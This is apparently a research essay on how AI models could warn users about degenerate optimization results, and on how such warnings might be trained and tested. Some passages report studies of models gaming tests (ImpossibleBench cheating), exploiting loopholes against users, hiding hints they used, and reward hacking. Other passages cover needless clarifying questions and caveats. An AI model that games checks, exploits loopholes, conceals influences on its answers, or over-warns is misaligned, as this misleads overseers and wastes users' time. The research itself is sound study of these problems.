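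A general caution such as "please check that this plan meets your needs" is nearly useless. It would be equally true of every plan, so it gives the manager no reason to look at the phone hours. A useful warning has four parts: the feature that the user might reject, the consideration that the objective left out, an alternative with its price, and the exact optimum, still on offer. The AI could write to the manager:

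> The plan that closes the most tickets, 200 a week, puts all 40 hours on email and leaves nobody to answer the phone. You didn't mention callers, so I don't know whether someone else covers them. If no one does, moving two hours each weekday from email to the phone would lower the total to 190, one fewer for each hour moved. Both plans are below, and you can use the first as it stands.

The message is about 80 words long and takes most people roughly 20 seconds to read. It starts with the answer, so a manager who wanted the email-only plan can stop after the first sentence. It gives the tradeoff per hour as well as for ten hours, because the AI chose two hours a day arbitrarily and the manager may prefer one. The AI also admits that it doesn't know whether someone else is answering the phones, which may well be the case.

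When an AI warns that a plan neglects callers, the most useful part of the warning is often how much fixing this would worsen the result on the stated objective. With that figure, the manager can decide whether the fix is worthwhile without guessing or asking the AI to run anything again.

The warning works only if it states accurately how much the extra requirement worsens the objective. The AI should solve the problem again with that requirement and report the result, or say that it's giving an estimate. It should also check the alternative as critically as it checked the optimum, because the alternative may have the same flaw. For example, a diet that limits bran may contain far too much molasses instead.

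If the AI suspects an error in the data, the alternative to offer is a corrected number. To warn Dantzig usefully, an AI would have pointed out that the menu contained 500 gallons of vinegar because the table listed vinegar's water content as zero, when vinegar is nearly all water. It could then have given him the menu that results from the correct figure. Giving him the cost of a menu with slightly less vinegar would have been of little use.

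Some optima have several problems at once. The toy shop's year-end plan was to borrow the whole credit line, leave suppliers unpaid and run down the stock. If the AI gave three separate warnings, the reader could easily skip the third. The AI could instead say in one sentence that the three steps raise the bank balance by a total of $85,000 without making the shop any richer. It could then list the steps and offer a plan that maximizes the balance plus stock minus debts.

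The warning should also be about the user's aims rather than the AI's. OpenAI gives the example of someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer mentions heavy regulation, which affects whether the plan will work, and then gives the plan. The bad one insists on discussing ethical questions first. An AI that lectured the help-desk manager about the dignity of callers would be making the same mistake, even if it was right about the callers.

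### Users who have already accepted the extreme

If the manager had written "I know this leaves the phone unanswered", the warning would be irritating. The remark lowers p, the chance of rejection, perhaps from 30% to 0.2%, which is below even the lowest threshold for a loss of 120 minutes. McCarl's million cattle are a similar case, since he had put in the absurd caps himself to find a mistake.

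A user's acceptance of a risk covers only what they understood. If the gambler who stakes everything on each of ten coin flips says "I'm comfortable with risk," that doesn't show they know they have a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing, so a sentence giving that figure is worth including. If they reply that they have 10,000 separate pots and want the highest total, the plan is sensible and the AI can drop the subject.

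The user's acceptance also covers only the extreme they accepted. Suppose the manager agrees to leave the phones alone and then adds a second team to the problem. If the new optimum gives one employee every weekend shift until June, the AI should bring it up, because the manager hasn't accepted that result.

The manager may have accepted a lack of phone cover only for the week of an office move. Cornelißen describes a rule in OpenAI's 2026 guidance that a request made in one context shouldn't become a permanent preference unless the user says so. But repeating the full warning every Monday is the kind of repetition that made clinicians stop accepting reminders. A short note such as "no phone cover, as last week" reminds the manager of the choice and takes almost no effort to read. A manager who has finished moving offices will see that the choice is out of date.

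Users can also turn warnings off. Someone running the same model 500 times with different budgets may want only the numbers, and a warning on every run would get in the way. The AI could instead report once, at the end, that 430 of the 500 plans had no phone hours. But if the user turned warnings off before anyone could have foreseen a loss of 100 hours, the AI has a fair reason to ask whether that instruction still applies.

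### Agents that act before anyone reads

Everything so far assumes that a person looks at the plan before anything happens. But an AI agent may have permission to book the shifts and notify the staff itself. If it does so before reporting that nobody will answer the phone, the warning may come too late to avert anything. In that case s is zero in the rule, so a warning is never worth giving, and the choice is between asking and staying silent. Asking is worth it when p is greater than k/L, a threshold of 25% for the help desk and 0.5% for the heating schedule.

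We can't assume that someone is watching closely. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. They seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. But an agent following a degenerate optimum may appear to be doing well until complaints come in.

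The agent can often avoid the choice by making its first step reversible. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 guidance, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended response is to show the user the list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails rather than delete them, so the user can recover them. A help-desk agent could likewise send out the rota as a draft that takes effect the next morning. The manager then gets the warning in time to avert most of the loss, and doesn't have to reply if the plan is fine.

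The agent can also carry out only the part that isn't in doubt. The email-only plan and the plan with phone cover both put at least 30 hours on email, so the agent can book those 30 hours now and ask the manager about the other ten. A slow reply then delays only a quarter of the rota.

Agents can also combine their questions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything. Before booking, the agent sends one message that sets out its plan, including nonstop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections. A question burdens the user mostly by interrupting them, so raising five doubts in one message is little more of a burden than raising one. Suppose five separate doubts each have a 0.2% chance of being justified, with 6,000 minutes at stake each time. None reaches the 0.5% threshold for asking, but together they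 come to about 1%, so a single message about all five is worthwhile.

The agent shouldn't solve the problem by going beyond its instructions. OpenAI's 2025 guidance required agents to stay within the scope the user had agreed to, even when stepping outside it looked better for the user. An agent with permission to schedule existing staff shouldn't hire a temp to answer the phone, however sure it is that the manager would approve. It can find out what a temp costs and include the price in its message.

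## How the behaviour could be trained

A brief search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published training run that teaches a model to warn users about degenerate optima. Anyone trying it would have to borrow from experiments on related skills, such as asking clarifying questions and admitting to shortcuts.

In the closest training run, models learned to repair requests rather than warn about their results. She, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The First Step of Decision Making*, had a language model insert errors into complete optimization problems, along with vague wording such as "approximately 80" that hints at where an error is. They then fine-tuned models to restore the originals. After training, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, repaired 86.8% of the errors, up from 43.8%, and solved 60.4% of the problems correctly, up from 32.5%.

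The model must have guessed some of those repairs. In 323 of the 414 test requests, the text left at least one correction open, so at least 323 of the 1,128 errors couldn't be corrected from the text alone, yet the model failed on only about 150 errors. It may have learned what kinds of mistakes the error-writing model tends to make, which wouldn't help much with a real manager. The fine-tuned model learned to fill gaps rather than point them out, although the full system built by She and colleagues also has a separate checker that sends open questions to the user.

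### Building pairs of problems

A developer can make a training example by taking a complete problem, deleting one constraint and solving it again. Suppose a library has $12,000 for new books and wants the most loans next year. A thriller costs $15 and gets 12 loans, and a picture book costs $10 and gets 6. The complete problem reserves at least $3,000 for picture books, so the best plan is 600 thrillers and 300 picture books, for 9,000 loans. Without that constraint, the best plan is 800 thrillers and no picture books, for 9,600 loans.

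A model that saw only examples like this would learn to warn whenever something is at zero. Each example therefore needs a twin in which the extreme answer is right:

| | Degenerate | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Background in the request | "We're the only library in town." | "The children's library next door buys its own books." |
| Exact optimum | 800 thrillers, 9,600 loans | 800 thrillers, 9,600 loans |
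| Good answer | Gives the plan, points out that it buys nothing for children, and says that each $1,000 moved to picture books costs 200 loans | Gives the plan |

The numbers and the optimum are identical, so the model can get both right only by considering who will use the books.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built similar twins for a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, in which an AI has to ask a person for facts missing from the request. A solver measures what each missing fact is worth by its regret, the loss that the safest plan can still suffer when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. For a constraint that only rules out plans, and a score where higher is better, this comes to:

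regret = (best score without the constraint − best score with it) / best score without it

capped at 1. For the library it is 600/9,600, or 6.25%. A regret of zero means that one plan is best either way. In Tang and colleagues' candy-blending task, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the blend, so not knowing it costs nothing. Deleting a constraint with zero regret gives the model nothing to warn about.

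Positive regret isn't enough, though, because the model also has to be able to guess what is missing. One of Tang and colleagues' hidden facts is that a company's vans hold 60 crates at most. Nobody could infer that from the request, and a model trained to warn about such things would learn to doubt everything. A sensible filter is to show the shortened request and its optimum to several people, and keep the pair only if most of them reject the plan for the same reason and accept it in the twin. (Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, also delete facts from business requests, but to test models rather than train them.)

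The training set should also include plenty of problems whose optima are not degenerate. If half the training problems have degenerate optima but only 5% of real requests do, the model will badly overestimate the risk. When it assigns an 80% probability that an optimum is degenerate, the true probability will be about 17%.

### A reward in minutes

A reward could credit the model for naming the omitted consideration and for estimating how much an alternative would give up on the stated objective, and penalize it for false alarms. The sizes of these rewards and penalties are hard to choose. If a good warning earns +1 and a false alarm earns −1, a model that maximizes the reward will warn only when it thinks the plan is more likely than not to be rejected, and that threshold is far too high for most plans.

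It's better to measure everything in the user's time, using the help desk's figures: 120 minutes for a bad optimum, half a minute to read a warning, and another 1.2 minutes for a false alarm. We assume that naming the omitted consideration prevents half the loss, and that also giving a correct price prevents 80%.

| Response | Reward if degenerate | Reward if acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 |
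| "Please check this meets your needs" | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Names the omitted consideration | 59.5 | −1.7 |
| Names it and prices an alternative | 95.5 | −1.7 |

With these numbers, the model does best by giving the full warning whenever the chance of rejection is above about 1.7%, which matches the threshold rule.

This calculation still leaves out the user's patience. Suppose each false alarm makes the user slightly less attentive, so that warnings over the next 1,000 requests avert 0.1 percentage points less of the loss. If 50 of those requests have degenerate optima, the false alarm wastes another 6 minutes. This raises the total time lost per false alarm from 1.7 to 7.7 minutes and the threshold to about 7.5%. The 0.1 is a guess, and the right threshold depends heavily on it, so developers would need to measure how quickly real users stop paying attention to warnings.

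The loss should also vary between problems. If it were 120 minutes in every training problem, the model would learn to treat a dull menu and a building full of burst pipes as equally urgent.

A model would soon find the loopholes in this reward, so it needs a few rules:

- A solver checks the price, and a wrong price earns no credit.
- Only the first two considerations count, or the model could list twenty and hope that one is right.
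- The answer must include the exact optimum and its true score. Otherwise the model could collect the reward by silently repairing the plan.

Evidence from clarifying questions supports penalizing interruptions during training. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the most questions in every set of tasks and had the largest total gains, but it gained the least per question in two of the sets. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its attempts at one set and gained the most per question there. A reward that ignored the user's time would favor GPT-5.2's approach. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers software tasks, adds that unnecessary questions can also make the work worse by filling the model's context with irrelevant answers.

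Developers would also have to decide which exchanges with the user to reward. *InfoPO* describes a method that rewards an exchange if it measurably changes what the AI does next. That is a reasonable start, but a change isn't always an improvement. *CLEAT* (2026) shows that the more informative of two questions can be the less valuable one, even if both are free and the answers are reliable. Learning which of 50 towns the library is in would give the AI more information than learning whether children use it, but probably wouldn't change the plan.

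### Lessons from clarifying questions

Researchers have the most experience with training models to ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models ask too little because raters see only the next reply. A rater who can't see the rest of the conversation takes a question as a delay and a confident answer as complete, even if the answer assumes too much.

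To solve this, they simulated several users for each question who wanted different answers. Each simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered. The preferred opening reply was the one that led to the right answer for the most users. Ties went to a direct answer, which discouraged needless questions. The table shows how well three small models' answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

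| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, by imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Plus a reward model that sees one reply | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Plus simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead clearly helped the models choose better questions, but it helped much less with deciding when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. It did better at answering directly when its direct answer would have been right (61.9% against 55.4%). A model trained to warn could similarly write good warnings but attach them to the wrong plans.

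Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own conversations in *STaR-GATE*. One model played a user with a hidden personality, and GPT-4, which could see the personality, wrote an ideal answer. The model in training held ten conversations for each task and user. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal answer most probable, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

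Two of their variants failed in ways this kind of training should avoid. After training only on the questions, the model kept asking questions and no longer answered. After training on GPT-4's ideal answers, it started inventing facts about users, because those answers relied on details it had never been given. The library example could easily cause the second problem. If the target answer proposed exactly $3,000 for picture books, a figure that appears only in the deleted constraint, the model would learn to make up requirements. The good answer in the table therefore gives a rate instead.

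STaR-GATE trains only on the best conversations. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also trains against the worst one in each batch. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the win rate against the untrained model from 73.8% to 83.2%. The win rate was only 61.3% when the model was trained on the contrast without first imitating good conversations. For warnings, this suggests training on good examples first, then contrasting them with bad ones, such as a vague caution on the degenerate problem or a specific but needless warning on its twin.

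Much of this training may be unnecessary. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model estimated how much the answer to each question would improve the result before asking it. On household planning tasks, this satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask, with a fifth of the questions and no training. The model also asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards. An AI with a solver could do something similar for warnings, since the solver already computes how much worse the alternative scores on the stated objective. The AI would still need a good estimate of how likely the user is to object, and training might be the best way to get one.

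### Training models to report on themselves

A model may notice a problem but not mention it if doing so makes the answer look worse. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to address this. After the model answers, it receives a separate request for a confession, which lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or judgment calls. OpenAI scored the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the main answer's score.

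In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and it admitted in its confession that it had failed. Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess only 4.4% of the time. When OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader the model could fool, the main answers got worse during training while the confessions got more accurate.

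A confession covers the spirit of the instructions as well as the letter, so in principle it should mention a degenerate optimum. But according to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions happened because the model was confused or didn't realize it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty helps when a model recognizes that the plan has no picture books but withholds this, not when it hasn't considered children at all. Training a model to warn also requires a penalty for false alarms, which confessions can do without because they take up none of the user's time unless someone shows them to the user.

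Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a small Llama model to write in its reasoning what was influencing its answers. They gave it multiple-choice questions with hints toward wrong answers, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. For two types of hint, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning that described the hint's influence. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, deliberately rewarding answers that followed the hints.

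The fine-tuned model learned to follow the hints almost every time, as did the versions without the fine-tuning. But on five types of hint that weren't in the fine-tuning, only 6% of its responses followed a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for ordinary training and 99% for a version trained to ignore hints. At least in this simple setting, a model taught to be open about a flaw can remain so after later training that rewards exploiting it.

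### How training can go wrong

The most obvious risk is that the model learns to add a caveat to everything. Turpin and colleagues saw this happen when they tracked how accurately a model admitted that a hint had influenced its answer. They used balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model admitted a real influence and how often it stayed quiet when there was none, so chance is 50%. It rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began to claim an influence almost every time. The admissions also became vaguer. Early ones often gave the answer the model would otherwise have chosen, while later ones mostly just mentioned a hint. Hints appeared in 90% of the training questions and unnecessary admissions weren't penalised, so training gave the model no incentive to hold back. Including many ordinary problems, penalising false alarms and giving no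 credit for vague cautions should all help.

A model might also learn surface features of the examples instead of learning to recognise the problem. In the library pair, the twin's background sentence is longer and mentions another library, so a model could learn to stay quiet whenever a request mentions a second building. To prevent this, the training set should include several versions that use the same words but still call for the warning. For instance, the model should warn if the request says "the children's library next door closed last year".

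Current models appear to find this distinction hard. Tang and colleagues tested four models without training them for the task. Before submitting a first attempt, the three that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that would change the plan, but also 32–41% of the matched facts that wouldn't. On the larger tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best, the gap between these rates disappeared, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task. It seems to have asked about things that sounded important without working out whether they affected the plan.

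Training on raters' preferences can also discourage warnings. Zhang and colleagues' single-reply reward model had mixed results, making Llama 3 slightly worse. Andukuri and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human preferences was associated with fewer follow-up questions, and OpenAI says that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. A rater comparing two library plans may well prefer the one without a warning at the end. The rater should instead see what follows from a plan, such as parents finding no new picture books in March. AI raters can also be influenced by the order of the answers. GPT-4 preferred TO-GATE's answers 90% of the time in one order and 76% in the other, so Dou and Liu averaged the two.

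Simulated users should also be able to lose patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains models with simulated users who answer a limited number of questions, and the model isn't told the limit. Similarly, simulated users who start skipping warnings after a few false alarms would teach a model to warn only when it matters.

Finally, much of the training for optimization tasks gives models no reason to warn anyone. *PEARL* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning to produce a correct formulation and code that pass verification. A warning earns no reward, as with benchmarks that check only the optimal value, and it lowers the score if the training also penalizes long answers. The training data can also leave out flaws in the problem statement. *OptiMind* (2025) has a language model study failed solutions and write hints for future models,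 but its instructions leave the hint blank when the problem itself is ambiguous. The remedy is to score the warning separately from the answer, as confessions are. The model then gets full marks for the exact optimum and can earn more by saying what is wrong with it.

### Examples or reasons

All these runs trained models on examples or on scores for their answers. A developer could instead train a model on written reasons, such as a document explaining why exact optimizers sacrifice what people leave unsaid and why pointless warnings backfire. Those reasons apply to a heating schedule as well as to a book order, whereas a model trained on an example about picture books might learn only about libraries. But the model might learn to repeat the explanation without acting on it. It also couldn't learn from reasons alone how often people object to a given plan, which it needs to know to avoid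 false alarms.

The brief literature search found no experiment that trained this behavior from written reasons or compared written reasons with examples. The evidence on examples shows that the lesson carries over to similar cases. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning by Turpin et al. raised how often the model admitted following unfamiliar types of hint from 8% to 43%, but they note that those hints were fairly similar to the ones in training. STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. She et al. tested on new problems, but the errors came from the same process as those in the training data. These results don't show whether a model trained on budgets and menus would warn a gambler about going all-in.

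Nobody knows which works better, so it would be reasonable to combine them by attaching a short reason to each example. For the library, the reasons might be "children use this library, and the plan buys nothing for them" and "another library already buys the children's books". Including these reasons gives the model the difference between the two requests directly, so it doesn't have to infer it from identical numbers.

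## How to test whether a model warns well

A test for comparing these training methods needs to measure separately whether the model notices that the user might reject the optimum, whether it warns the user, and whether it avoids warning when the optimum is fine. A single score would hide these differences. For example, a model that overlooks callers and one that considers them but doesn't mention them would both give the help-desk manager an email-only plan with no warning. A model that warns about everything would score higher than either in this case.

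### Noticing and saying

Models can notice much more than they mention. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions that contained hints. They mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of their explanations, but when asked afterwards, they said they had seen it 99.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the models deliberately left it out. That may be too strong, because a model asked about a hint can look back and find one it had missed.

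*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that its measure of admitted failures can't detect a failure that a model recognized but never mentioned. A test of warnings has the same difficulty. A partial remedy is to copy the conversation after the model has answered and ask the model in the copy, "What, if anything, would this person dislike about the plan?" The tester should ask this about good plans too, because a model that names a problem with every plan hasn't shown that it noticed anything.

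The scoring method in Gomez (2026), *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, would suit warnings. Coding agents worked on nine problems whose automatic checkers had known faults, and Gomez scored their reasoning, final answers and formal reports separately. A grading model first looked for any concern without knowing what the fault was. It then compared the concern with the real fault and rated it at one of three levels: vague unease, a description of the fault, or a description with a fix. For the help desk, these would be "something may be off here", "nobody answers the phone", and "nobody answers the phone, and ten hours of cover would lose you ten tickets".

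A warning should count only if it appears in the final answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) applies this rule to clarifying questions, giving no credit for doubts in a model's private reasoning, which the manager never sees.

### A model has to reach the optimum first

Suppose a model plans the help desk by hand and gives the phones ten hours because help desks usually answer their phones. Its plan doesn't leave the phones unanswered, so the lack of a warning doesn't show whether the model warns well. A stronger model might find the 200-ticket plan and present it without a warning. The stronger model would look worse on the test, even if the weaker one would also have failed to warn about that plan.

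This is a practical problem because models often miss the optimum when they work without a solver. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 fully specified problems from ten areas of business planning. A program checked every constraint and compared each answer with the proven optimum. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of the problems, and no model gave answers that were both feasible and within 0.1% of the best score in more than 30.5%. The feasible answers were usually good, averaging 89% to 96% of the best possible score. On problems about where to open facilities, the models satisfied every constraint 85% of the time on average but never reached the optimum, so none of them would have discovered that it was degenerate if it had been.

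Newer models would probably score higher, and a solver helps a great deal. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a June survey, lists the best results for systems that use a solver: 97.3% on simple linear programs, 57% on industrial problems, and 31.1% on a hand-checked set of retail problems with many interacting constraints. It also cites an estimate that 15% to 54% of the reference answers in such benchmarks are wrong, so the first two figures are rough. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026), from October, still found that models without a solver did not reliably satisfy the constraints. In one of its three tasks, valid answers were often close to optimal, but which answers counted as valid depended on how strictly the researchers enforced an equality.

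Models also report scores that are too good. In *ASTOR* (2026), when models wrote code for a solver directly, 47 of their wrong answers beat the true optimum and 22 fell short of it. The usual cause was a dropped constraint. If the manager had asked for phone cover and the model left it out, the email-only plan would be the model's mistake, and a warning that the manager "didn't mention callers" would be false.

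A tester can deal with both problems by running every request twice, once with a verified optimum supplied and once with the model using a solver to find the optimum itself. The first run measures only how well the model warns, while the second shows how it would do in practice. A large gap between the two results suggests that the model has trouble with solving.

### Tests of missing information

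The closest existing benchmark for optimization is OR-Clarify, which Ge and colleagues built from complete business problems. They split each problem into single facts, left the setting and the numbers visible, and hid roughly half of the facts about the objective, constraints and assumptions that could change the mathematical model. The benchmark has 100 cases, each with one to five hidden facts, for a total of 178. The model being tested can question a simulated user, who answers only what it asks. It gets credit for a fact only if it raises that specific point before saying it is ready, so a general question like "Is there anything else I should know?" gets no credit.

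Ge and colleagues also count silent assumptions. A model makes one when it treats a hidden fact as settled without checking it, for example by stating that every delivery route ends at the depot. If the model lists the point as unresolved, it isn't counted as a silent assumption.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the four models tested, recovering every core fact in 58.3% of runs. The others were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and all four now have newer competitors. Opus 4.8 still made 0.42 silent assumptions per run when it asked questions freely, and 0.46 when it offered the user a choice of answers.

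Ge and colleagues' own method, InterOPT, keeps a list of gaps that could change the model and draws its questions from it. With DeepSeek V4 Pro and multiple-choice questions, it recovered every core fact in 67.5% of runs, compared with 50.6% for the baseline. But it asked about 10.0 questions per run and the baseline asked 2.35, or roughly 45 extra questions for each extra run in which it recovered everything. With free-form questions, InterOPT recovered every core fact in only 53.8% of runs and stopped too early in 40.6%, while an interview adapted from ORPilot recovered every core fact in 58.3%.

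OR-Clarify only partly overlaps with the problem of degenerate optima. The questioning ends before anyone has solved the problem, so the model never sees an absurd solution, such as 500 gallons of vinegar, to react to. Many of the hidden facts are also impossible to guess, such as whether a factory may deliver late. Every case hides at least one fact, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would avoid questioning a complete request. The count of silent assumptions would still be useful for testing warnings, though. A library plan with no picture books rests on the assumption that nobody needs them, and a warning states that assumption.

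Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, cover more subjects with AskBench. They took questions from four existing tests in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. A language model removed or blurred important details in 400 questions and added confident false claims to another 400. Each question has a list of points that the tested model must ask about or correct before answering. On the questions with missing or blurred details, Gemini 2.5 Pro had resolved all of those details in only 12.4% of its answers, and GPT-4.1 in 11.8%.

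Training a small model on such lists raised its figure from 21.4% to 67.9%, and its accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%. On a separate benchmark that also includes clear requests, the trained model asked about 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. Zhao and colleagues' scores for clear requests are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight such requests. Still, this drop in direct answers is the result to worry about with warnings, and a benchmark without clear requests would not have shown it. *CLEAT* makes a similar point about the same benchmark, that methods that ask equally often on vague requests can differ substantially in how well they tell vague from clear.

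*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 112 data-science tasks with an ambiguous version. In one group of 51, the ambiguous version leaves out which of two plausible columns to predict. When not invited to ask questions, five models chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of these tasks, about what guessing would give, and never flagged the ambiguity. When they could ask one question, a permissive prompt led them to ask needlessly on the clear versions, while a conservative prompt led them to guess silently on the ambiguous ones.

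### Knowing what the user meant and ignoring it

A model can understand a request and still not act on it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. Nearly all the models, including every large one, correctly answered that the user wanted more than one, but Llama 3.1 70B gave the user exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials.

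A second experiment used tax laws and card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which have two readings. Choi and colleagues included each rule twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always preferred the same reading would get an average score. They also included unambiguous rules, which the larger models mostly followed. Several models switched readings to suit their goal, though none came close to doing so every time. In the third experiment, which used 36 short stories about requests from bosses, colleagues and subordinates, the same models that had given away one object showed more loophole-seeking.

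These models are old by now, and unlike an assistant planning a rota, they had an explicit goal that conflicted with the user's. But the experiment shows why a test should do more than ask a model what the user probably wants. A model could answer that correctly for the help desk and still hand over the email-only plan, particularly if its training rewarded only the best score.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests in programming tasks to contradict the written description, and told models to follow the description. A model could then pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 passed this way in 76% of one set of realistic software tasks, but in only 2.9% of a set of shorter problems.

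The cheating rate depended heavily on the prompt and on whether the model could report the problem instead. On another version of the shorter problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On software tasks with contradictory tests, letting it stop and flag the problem for a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, although the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Gomez found a similar effect in eight newer models. They cheated in 23.6% of runs by default, 15.0% when they had a tool for reporting faults, and 5.3% when they also had a written policy against cheating. Gomez had left out models that rarely cheated to begin with, so the default rate for models in general is lower than 23.6%.

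A test should vary how much room the answer format leaves for a warning. If the instructions allow only a table of hours, a model that gives no warning may just be following them. The test should also include the same requests with a notes field and with no required format.

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, but later evidence doesn't support a simple trend. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating in its evaluation. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), 36 of 49 apparent passes by Claude Fable 5 on a software benchmark were violations, compared with 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers would need to repeat a test of warnings for each new model, since one version's score may be a poor guide to the next version's.

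### Scoring against a written rule

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Model Spec, which includes guidance on raising consequences that users have overlooked. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. A grading model reads each response with the Model Spec and a short rubric, then gives it five scores from 1 to 7. A response counts as compliant if its median score is at least 6. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

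The test has fewer than three conversations per clause, so it can't measure any single behavior precisely. Guo and Wolfe say that it uses simple everyday requests and doesn't weight them by how often they occur, and they advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The test also predates the October 2026 Model Spec. Their check on the grader is well worth copying. They wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader agreed with the labels. A grader for warnings should pass the same kind of check on specific warnings, vague cautions and justified silence.

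A written rule can also be too unclear to grade against. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers according to a written policy. Seven of the 50 tasks depended on a clause with more than one defensible reading, but the benchmark accepted only one. One such clause allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents took this to mean that the booking had to be changed or cancelled first. The answer key did not require this, and only one of 24 runs on the two affected tasks passed.

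GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models did only about five points worse on the seven. Seven tasks are too few to say much about GPT-5 in particular, but the low scores clearly don't measure ability alone. When the benchmark's maintainers revised these tasks, they left the policy unchanged and gave opposite answers to two tasks that depend on the same unclear rule.

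An instruction to warn "when appropriate" causes the same problem. One grader might insist on a warning about the unanswered phone, while another might find it reasonable to assume that a different team takes the calls. A model would then lose points for disagreeing with its grader. The decision should be left to the manager, who knows who answers the phone.

### A direct test

None of these benchmarks measures warnings about degenerate optima directly. A test that did could work like this:

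1. Collect optimization requests from people with real decisions to make, and solve each one exactly.
2. Before showing the authors their optimum, ask whether they would accept certain features, such as a week without phone cover. Mix in features that the optimum doesn't have.
3. Show them the optimum. Ask whether they would use it, what is wrong with it if not, and how much of the score they would give up to fix it.
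4. For each optimum they reject, write a twin request in which the same optimum is fine, as in the paired training data, and have someone in that position confirm it.
5. Give the model every request, with and without the verified optimum, and score what it tells the user.

The second step helps separate omitted considerations from changes of mind, because the author has to object to the feature before seeing it in a plan. The questions might create the objection, so only half of the authors should get them. If that half rejects noticeably more optima than the other half, the questions are affecting their judgments.

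The test also needs a large sample of ordinary requests. Half of the requests in a set of twins have degenerate optima, but the share in real use is probably far smaller. Suppose a model flags 90% of degenerate optima and 10% of acceptable ones. On 500 of each, it gives 450 correct warnings and 50 false alarms, so 90% of its warnings are right. On 1,000 ordinary requests of which 50 are degenerate, it gives 45 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so only 32% of its warnings are right.

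If p is the share of requests with degenerate optima, d the share of those that the model flags, and f the share of acceptable optima that it flags:

share of warnings that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For the same model, the share of warnings that are correct is 69% when p, the share of requests with a degenerate optimum, is 20%, but only 8% when p is 1%. The tester should therefore report the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f separately, and measure f on ordinary requests rather than on the twins, which are designed to be confusing.

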